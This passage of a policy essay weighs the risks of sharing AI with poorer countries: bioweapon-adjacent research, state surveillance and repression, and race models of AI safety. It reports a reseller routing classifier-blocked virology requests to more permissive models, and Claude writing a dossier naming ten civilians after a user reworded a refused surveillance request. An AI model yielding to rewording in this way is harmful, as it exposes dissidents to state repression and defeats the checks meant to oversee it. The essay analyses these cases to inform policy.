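Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers rare evidence from real use. It describes five cases in which scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Several of the scientists were working on state-supported projects, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

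In one case, a reseller's platform gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The platform then sent such requests to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could get help only from two of Anthropic's weaker models, and most of that help was clerical.

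The ban on whole countries evidently didn't keep these scientists out. Blocking particular requests achieved more, at least where it made people switch to weaker models. But in a third case Claude drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A classifier can't determine how someone will use the result, so Anthropic concludes that only programmes for trusted users can safely provide the strongest biological capabilities.

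Nationality is a poor guide to which individuals are dangerous. A lone attacker could live anywhere, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was a US Army scientist. As with cyberattacks, paying for people to use a public model with its normal safeguards adds little risk. Giving trained virologists a model without those safeguards is riskier in any country, because they already have the skill and often the materials. Vetting reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since the Army scientist had presumably passed security checks.

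AI could also save time for a state with a secret weapons programme, which already has laboratories and staff. Its scientists might pass every identity check and believe that their work is defensive, as many in the Soviet Union's programme did. Controls on information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate, so a supplier can't rely on international inspections to find out what a recipient's laboratories are doing. It makes sense to restrict a particular programme's access when there are serious grounds to suspect it, which is a much narrower rule than refusing every researcher in a country.

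### Who would suffer, and who could benefit

Covid-19 gives some support to the claim that poorer countries would suffer most from an outbreak. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with 53% of them in lower-middle-income countries, which have a little over two-fifths of the world's people. Low-income countries accounted for only 4%, partly because their populations are young, and perhaps also because many deaths there go unrecorded. A disease that mainly killed children would have a different pattern. The poorest countries also waited longest for vaccines, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten of their people had received a dose.

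This vulnerability is a reason both for caution and for sharing defences. AI can sort clinic records, news reports and genetic sequences for signs of an unusual outbreak. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes it as transforming how health workers build surveillance systems. Early detection anywhere benefits everyone. For example, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant in November 2021 and warned the rest of the world. A team doing similar work today might find that a public model blocks its virology requests, and need vetted access.

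AI could also make up for a shortage of specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* describes an exercise in which five teams, each with biologists and skilled AI users, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a country with one plant pathologist, or none, could gain a lot. The same kind of help would let a trained attacker work outside their own field.

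A faster design tool would save little of the time it takes to get a vaccine to people. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but trials took most of 2020, and factories needed much longer to make enough doses. Even with one, a country without a vaccine factory or a supply contract would have to wait for other countries' surplus.

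## Does sharing AI help governments monitor and repress people?

An AI provider can hope for the local government's help in catching hackers or would-be poisoners, because they are usually breaking local law. With surveillance, the government itself may be doing the harm. It also signs the sharing agreement, vouches for the users and appoints the judges who would hear a complaint, so checking users' identities does little to help. Officials who monitor the president's critics may be acting legally if such criticism is a crime.

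Governments spied on their citizens long before AI, but they needed many people to do it. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, and many more informers. Few poor countries could afford an operation of that size. AI could change what governments can do mainly by replacing that labour.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

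The strongest evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial recognition. They identified the purchases from almost three million government contracts. When unrest rose in a district, the local police bought more facial recognition in the next quarter. Forces that bought it went on to hire fewer officers and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

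It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They found that weather that usually goes with protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely places differed) in past purchases cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

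Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, so a city with a lot of facial recognition might also have a harsher police force or better public services. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, so it's unlikely that modern, well-run cities were simply calmer. But police who buy AI may also crack down in ways that don't appear in the contracts. The estimate is also imprecise. Going by the published margins of error, facial recognition alone could have reduced the effect of the weather by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half. China also has identity records for nearly everyone and a large police force to act on a match, so the same software would do less for a government that had neither.

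### Sales to other governments

In 2019 Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance, including about half of the advanced democracies. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, built on Feldstein's sources to compile a database of 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers from 36 countries and buyers from 136. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies 215.

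Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought more, averaging 18.2 deals compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China (2.2 deals on average, compared with 1.6) and less from the United States (0.8, compared with 2.4). Beraja and colleagues then allowed for differences in wealth and distance, and compared these sales with China's exports of other advanced technologies. China's surveillance exports were still tilted towards autocracies and weak democracies, by about 22 percentage points, but American exports were not.

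Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance systems in years of unrest, which suggests they wanted the systems for political control. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in sales of other advanced technologies.

Elections became less free and fair in the countries that bought more of these systems during unrest. The purchases may not have caused the decline, since a government that is tightening control might buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Beraja and colleagues favour that explanation, and they found a similar but less certain link with American systems. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought heavily from China during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. A difference of four countries is too small to be conclusive.

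The database relies on company announcements, and some of the buyers were private firms. It shows who bought surveillance systems, but not whom they watched or whether anyone went to prison as a result. It ends in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

### What language models add

Police can use facial recognition to identify people at a protest, then use a language model to read and translate what those people wrote beforehand and compile it into a dossier. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models can now do some intelligence tasks that once needed scarce, highly trained experts. One of the skills tested was locating people from fragments of information.

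A case in Mali suggests how much labour AI could save in surveillance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a consultant in Bamako used Claude to do the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. That is roughly one for every person in the country. Anthropic believes the consultant was working with Mali's state intelligence service. Mali is one of the world's poorest countries, and such a system would normally have taken a team of programmers or an expensive foreign contractor. Anthropic also found people linked to the governments of China and Iran using Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

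Some of these operations targeted people who had fled abroad. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, analysed Anthropic's cases for Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that studies digital threats to civil society. A Chinese-language summary of their work and Anthropic's, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), gives several examples. One system automatically reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news reports a day. Another operation had more than 255 fake social media accounts ready, though Anthropic saw no sign that it had used them on real targets before the ban. Claude refused some requests, but not reliably. In one domestic case, it first declined to write a surveillance report, then produced guidance naming ten civilians after the user reworded the request.

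OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes similar users. One, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The user didn't ask for help building the software, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had built it. Other users asked who funded a critic's account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which didn't answer either question.

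Another banned user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, had ChatGPT polish reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the campaign based on those reports, though the company couldn't verify many of the details. According to the reports, 300 people worked on the campaign in one province alone, and some operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. ChatGPT refused to help the user with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the operation apparently went ahead without its help. The police seem to have done most of their monitoring and profiling with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, run on their own machines.

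Later bans involved people who used the vocabulary of China's public security system. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), they wanted ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing data, but didn't explain how to collect the data.

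All these cases come from the companies' own monitoring, so they leave out anyone who avoided detection or used a different model. They also don't show that the work led to an arrest or an attack. They suggest that access to a hosted model matters far more to some governments than to others. China's police have large staffs and their own capable models, and seem to have used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, while in Mali one person with a subscription may have replaced a whole engineering team.

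### Which kinds of sharing matter?

A finished surveillance product helps a government most if it doesn't already have one. It comes with cameras, software and often the supplier's engineers. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Any government with enough money can already buy such a system, but among contracts in the database with a known price, a typical one cost about $22 million. A grant or cheap loan could make a real difference to a low-income country. But foreign aid doesn't seem to explain past sales, since countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI.

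General cloud compute is harder to judge, because the same machines can train a weather model or search through private messages. Reading text takes little compute. Suppose a security service could collect 40 messages a day, each 20 words long, from each of Mali's 25 million SIM cards, for a total of 20 billion words. If a small open-weight model cost 20 cents per million words to run, reading them all would cost $4,000 a day. Analysing live video from thousands of cameras would cost far more. For text, the difficulty is getting the messages, which depends on phone companies' cooperation and on whether people use encrypted apps. Withholding a large data centre would therefore do little to prevent this kind of surveillance, though supplying one could make it easier to hide unless the operator could check what its customers were running.

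Access to a hosted model gives a government skilled labour, as in Mali. The provider can close the account, but that may come too late. In one case in Anthropic's report, the user had already built a surveillance system that ran entirely on local models, so closing the account didn't shut it down. Subsidised accounts for students or small businesses would add little to a state's power, but an account for an intelligence service could add a lot, even with the usual safeguards.

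Applications for health or farming are much safer. Software that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves is no use for finding dissidents, and the Chinese results for hospitals and schools suggest that AI bought for ordinary public services doesn't suppress protest. The danger is in the personal data a programme collects. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency had shared data on Rohingya refugees with Bangladesh, which passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled. A farming app that records names, phone numbers and locations could expose its users in the same way, so one that works without an account would be safer.

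### Is it fair to single out poorer countries?

Supplier governments use these tools themselves. American police use facial recognition to search for suspects, and have arrested innocent people because of false matches. A government in Africa or Asia could reasonably ask why it should face a test that the supplier doesn't apply at home.

The usual answer is that courts, elections and a free press limit the damage in a democracy. Export data give this some support, since mature democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest showed no clear decline in the quality of their elections. But election quality is a crude measure that would miss harm to a minority the police watch more closely than everyone else.

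A country's income is a poor guide to how its government will use AI. Voters in Ghana, Malawi and Senegal, none of them rich countries, have removed governing parties since 2024. The Gulf monarchies are far richer but allow much less opposition. Tech Policy Press points to the region's record of using technology for surveillance and cross-border repression, and notes that the United States has nonetheless relaxed limits on advanced chip exports there. Restricting only low- and middle-income countries would miss some of the governments most likely to misuse AI and penalise countries where voters can remove the government.

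Judging each government on its record works better, but governments change. Myanmar's capital began using Huawei cameras with facial recognition in December 2020, under an elected government. Less than two months later, the army seized power and took control of the cameras, and by then no supplier could easily have taken them back.

### Human-rights conditions on exports

Some export laws take repression into account. Since 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has considered the risk of human-rights abuse when reviewing licence applications for most controlled goods. Before then, it did so mainly for police equipment. A 2021 EU regulation lets governments require a licence to export surveillance technology that isn't on the control list if it may be used for internal repression or serious human-rights violations.

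The United States has enforced its policy mostly by blacklisting organisations. In October 2019 it restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. They included police bureaus and the surveillance companies Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii. The restrictions limit what Americans can sell to Hikvision, but they don't stop Hikvision from selling cameras to other countries. China's export law doesn't list human rights among the grounds for refusing a licence.

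A blacklist can work when a company depends on American suppliers or customers. In February 2024 the United States blacklisted Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment Egypt's government had already been using for years to monitor and censor the internet. Sandvine replaced its leadership and began pulling out of dozens of countries, and the United States took it off the list that October.

European enforcement has also tended to come late. German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher in 2023 over unlicensed sales to Turkey, more than a year after the company went bankrupt. The EU's 2021 rule covers products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it is unclear whether it applies to openly visible street cameras. A general-purpose language model would be even harder to fit into that definition.

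Exports of advanced chips need licences, but recent US policy has focused on keeping the chips from China, as in the November rule on countries with a high risk of diversion. This does little to stop an approved buyer from using the chips for repression at home. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that authoritarian governments could use exported American chips for harmful purposes. A licence condition meant to prevent repression would have to specify which agencies may use a data centre and for what, and let someone outside the government check.

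Three of the 23 American companies in the export database had published their own bans: IBM on sales to certain kinds of regime, Microsoft on sales to police departments, and Google on sales to any government. These bans don't explain why American exports went mainly to democracies, because that was already true before Microsoft announced the first one in 2018.

For hosted models, a company's usage policy is often the main human-rights condition. Anthropic forbids people to use Claude for surveillance or profiling without consent. Pundyk and colleagues recommend that AI companies look for suspicious combinations of requests, since requests to monitor a community, locate its members and guess their politics may each look innocent alone. They also recommend that companies warn the targeted communities. Google and Apple already alert their own users to attacks by states, but someone named in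 a dossier written with Claude may never have had an Anthropic account, so a warning would have to go to the whole community, in a language its members can read. By 8 November, nearly a month after the proposals appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had not publicly responded.

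## Do more AI developers mean a more dangerous race?

Racing is dangerous because a developer in a hurry might release a system before learning to control it. Critics fear that sharing advanced AI would increase this danger by adding competitors. They are right only if extra competitors make the race more dangerous and sharing would create them. Researchers have studied the effect of extra competitors mainly with mathematical models. Whether sharing would create any depends mostly on the cost of building a frontier model.

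### A model of the race

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to be the first to build an extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 that chooses a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.5. If that score wins, the chance of disaster is 70%.

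A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity, the team's loss from the rival's win. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin L. The leader chooses a safety level s. The runner-up starts L behind, so it can win only with a safety level below s − L. That level is also its chance of success, so trying to overtake is worth at most s − L. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. The runner-up therefore holds back if

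s(1 − e) ≥ s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of L/e, capped at 1.

With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, for instance, the lead is 0.2. If e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster is 80% likely. If e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and if e is 0.2 or less, it takes full precautions.

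Extra teams matter because they tend to shrink the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, then n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). With e at 1, average safety falls from one third with two teams to one sixth with five. The formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive also gives the figures for milder enmity:

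| Number of teams | Average safety if e = 1 | Average safety if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 6 | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% |

Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are about as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1. Each additional team also reduces safety by less than the one before. When enmity is 1, adding a third team lowers average safety by about eight percentage points, but adding a sixth lowers it by only two or three.

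### What the result depends on

These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a simplified model. In it, there is a single race with a single prize, and a team can always gain speed by giving up an equal amount of safety. No customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team, and nobody can pause after a near miss. If capability varies more widely, skimping on safety gains a team relatively less and the race becomes safer. Doubling the range of capabilities has the same effect on safety as halving enmity, at least when teams know one another's capabilities. Nobody has measured enmity or the range of capabilities among real AI developers.

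The leader's safety level also depends only on its lead over the runner-up. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, a third team at 0.5 would change nothing, but one at 0.8 would halve both the lead and the leader's safety level. Extra teams increase the average danger because the model draws every team's capability from the same range, which gives a sixth team a one in three chance of ranking in the top two. A real university group with only a few chips would have almost no chance of ranking that high.

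The risk also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, average safety is higher but still falls as teams join, from one half with two teams to one fifth with five (again with enmity, e, at 1). If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With e at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

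Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information usually increases the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found that revealing capabilities usually reduces it, except when rivalry is intense and a team can almost guarantee victory by neglecting safety. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a bleaker result than either, because the advantage of coming first is so large that competitors deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. Small changes in a model's assumptions can therefore change how cautious the competitors are and whether adding another one matters.

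### When a laggard catches up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that learn over time. In each round, a state can wait until it knows more, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

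A state that is far behind gains little by gambling on technology it doesn't understand, so it waits, and risk is often lowest then. As it becomes more capable, its choice depends on its enmity toward the leader. If it could accept losing, it keeps waiting, and the race becomes more dangerous only when it catches up. If it dreads losing and its technology has a fair chance of working, it gambles while it is still behind. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the state can then compete with a version it understands.

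Stafford and colleagues also tried the model with three states. The race was safest with one leader and two laggards when enmity was low or the laggards' technology was poor, and safest with a three-way tie when enmity was high and the technology was good. They still suspect that extra competitors would add risk if states can't keep secrets, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting. Higher enmity never made the race safer in their model.

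On this account, a transfer is dangerous when it gives a hostile state a small chance of winning the race where it had none before. A transfer that leaves a country far from the frontier does little harm.

Shared safety research can also raise the total risk. If a technology is so risky that both states are holding it back, a small improvement in its safety may persuade them to use it. A large enough improvement still reduces the risk.

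### Cheaper compute

Most proposals for sharing would make compute cheaper for someone. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how cheaper compute would affect safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' combined performance. In one version, any developer can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can.

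When identical developers all pay the same price for compute, the effect of making it cheaper depends on how much harder safety becomes as systems become more capable. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If it quadruples the compute it spends on each, its performance doubles. Its chance of avoiding disaster might rise to 85% if the extra performance makes safety only slightly harder, but might fall to 74% if it makes safety much harder, despite the extra compute spent on safety. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, but chatbot behaviour is weak evidence about catastrophic accidents.

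A subsidy for one developer can also make the race either safer or more dangerous. A very large one makes it safe, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A modest one often makes the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that halves the price one developer pays for compute. They found that when safety is expensive, it is best to subsidise neither developer. Subsidising the weaker one did more damage than subsidising the stronger one, because narrowing the gap puts both under more pressure to cut corners.

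Subsidising whichever developer cares more about safety improves safety if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two developers are more alike, the subsidy can reduce safety, because the rival takes fewer precautions to keep up. In some cases it was better to subsidise the developer that minded disaster less. With a comfortable lead, that developer could take more precautions, and its cautious rival didn't respond by abandoning its own.

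Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of values, not by proving them mathematically. The number of developers is also fixed, so the model is a better guide to a large chip sale to an existing competitor than to a grant that might create a new competitor.

### What it costs to compete

The most expensive known training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The true maximum may be higher, since companies disclose little about their newest closed models. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend in costs continued. Some strong models have cost far less. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost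 a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Willison (2025).

These figures cover only the final run, which comes after months of experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of the models it released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A country that budgeted only for the final run would therefore set aside about a tenth of what OpenAI spent.

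The leaders' budgets have grown a lot since then. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, as Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of this money pays for running models for customers, whose payments offset some of the cost. Anthropic has taken in $11.5 billion of revenue in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). A new developer would have no customers to help cover its costs.

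Buildings and machines are just as expensive. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The upfront cost is roughly what Kenya's government spends in a year. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Following the leading AI developers costs much less than becoming one of them. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai $216 million in the most recent 12-month periods they had disclosed. Denain and Wu explain that a follower can skip many failed experiments by reading the leaders' papers, training on their models' answers, or concentrating on what it knows to be possible. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train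 on. The evidence that followers spend less on experiments is mixed. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

Z.ai's example is the best argument that sharing could create serious competitors. A year after the period in which it spent $216 million, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Its budget had probably grown by then, but surely not to OpenAI's level. A developer that close could put pressure on the leaders, especially if it gave its model away.

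But few low- and middle-income countries could copy Z.ai, which could draw on China's engineers, cloud providers and investors. In 2024, India's government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI programme, which covers compute, training, data and start-ups. That is about $250 million a year, not much more than one second-tier Chinese company spent on research compute alone. Even China's top six developers together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

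Denain and Wu's figures also suggest that know-how may matter more than additional chips to a company that already has a cluster and a training team. If most of a leader's research compute goes on finding out what works, a detailed account of what worked could save such a company billions of dollars, though it would be of little use to a ministry with no cluster or training team.

### How much compute do poorer countries have?

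By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The equivalent of perhaps 12 to 16 million H100s was running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than a million, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, these three were the best-equipped developers, and all five combined probably used less than half of the total.

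Those estimates divide compute by company, and the figures by country are less reliable. In early 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues surveyed the world's AI supercomputers and found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of all AI chips. If it was roughly representative, all other countries, including Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe, shared the remaining 10%.

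The World Bank still classed China as an upper-middle-income country in 2025, so low- and middle-income countries together held at least 15% on this count, nearly all of it in China. The rest of the group must have had less than 10%, and probably far less. India's public programme, one of the largest in any lower-middle-income country, offered researchers and companies about 38,000 chips by the end of 2025. Even if every chip had been as powerful as an H100, the total would have been about 2% of what OpenAI used.

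Cheap electricity won't do much to change this. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank study of 85 countries, found that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware is the main expense and has a world price. Modest problems with finance, regulation or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap power. Governments also have little money to make up the difference. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026) points to high public debt and recommends helping businesses use AI productively.

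Not every government wants to compete at the frontier. *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, a 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times, argues that the region needs technology that is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible. A ministry with those aims might adapt an existing open-weight model to Khmer or Tagalog. It would then be an AI developer, but it would not be competing in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

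Any realistic amount of sharing with poorer countries is therefore very unlikely to create a frontier competitor. A gift of 10,000 H100s would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including buildings and networks, and would be a huge advance for most universities. But it would equal only about 0.6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has grown since. A large group of countries that pooled their money might do better, but it would still have to recruit people whom the leading companies can pay far more.

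An unexpected breakthrough could still let a developer with a small budget enter the race. If someone found a way to train a leading model with a hundredth of the compute, today's budgets would be a poor guide to who could compete. But the existing leaders could use the same method with a hundred times as many chips, so they might soon be ahead again.

### The Gulf states

Cost is much less of an obstacle for Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are high-income countries. Abu Dhabi's state investment funds manage well over a trillion dollars. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, more than twice the power capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The campus would cost about $190 billion at the typical price estimated by Epoch AI.

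The Emirates have also trained large models of their own. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023, and it was among the strongest open-weight models at the time. Money was enough to bring the Emirates near the front of the open-weight field, but not to keep them there, and developers in the United States and China soon overtook Falcon 180B.

How Gulf data centres affect the race depends on who uses the chips. OpenAI is due to be the main user of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which would give an existing leader more compute. In Jensen and colleagues' model, that could improve safety if the lead became very large, or reduce safety if rivals cut corners to keep up. Chips for a local developer are more likely to add a competitor. In May 2025 Reuters reported preliminary terms under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips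 a year, including 100,000 for the Emirati company G42. That many chips would have more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, but OpenAI had about 17 times as much two years later.

A supplier that worries about racing should therefore pay more attention to the local developer's share than to the size of the campus. It should also consider how other powers will see the project. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". If China's government sees the Gulf data centres the same way, they could make it more afraid of losing, and that fear is what leads the laggard described by Stafford and colleagues to start gambling.

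### Are developers racing already?

Some developers have said in writing that they might change their behaviour in response to a rival's. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

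Anthropic's safety policy had contained a similar provision since 2024. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. In that case, the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were pushing ahead.

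These clauses rest on marginal risk, the risk a release adds, which is lower once a rival has released a similar model. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all, much as the runner-up sets the leader's safety level in the race model. The clauses also prove less than actual cuts to safety would, because they only record what a company reserves the right to do. A public rule with conditions is also better than a quiet decision to do less on safety.

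There is some evidence that developers have rushed. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google, under pressure from ChatGPT, had released its Bard chatbot despite internal warnings. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests through in a single week to meet a launch date, though the company denied cutting corners. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's latest models had only days, while a tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. These accounts come mainly from employees and outside testers. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, because developers have automated much of the work, but the people quoted thought risks were being missed.

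Developers don't always rush. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders first. Mythos was ahead of its competitors on hacking tests, and we would expect from Armstrong and colleagues' model that a company with a clear lead can be this cautious without falling behind. A single case can't test their model, though, and Anthropic was still earning money from its other products, which may also have made it easier to wait.

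The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how a new competitor affects the race. R1 rivalled OpenAI's best model on many reasoning tests, and DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, let anyone download it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". The competition had led OpenAI to move faster, though Altman didn't say that it would do less safety work.

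DeepSeek reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost only about $5.6 million, which encouraged hopes that any country could do the same. The figure excluded the cost of earlier experiments, staff and the chips themselves. DeepSeek also had some of the best engineers in China and the backing of a wealthy hedge fund that had been buying AI chips for years. A development programme that rents a few hundred chips for a university would not provide that funding, chip supply or expertise.

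## Can sharing AI slow a race instead of speeding it up?

A leading country could offer AI technology, access or money to other countries that agree to stay out of the race or follow safety rules, which might leave fewer competitors. Nuclear policy has a precedent for this, since states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with nuclear energy. Such a deal works only if each side has a reason to keep its word.

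### A deal that enforces itself

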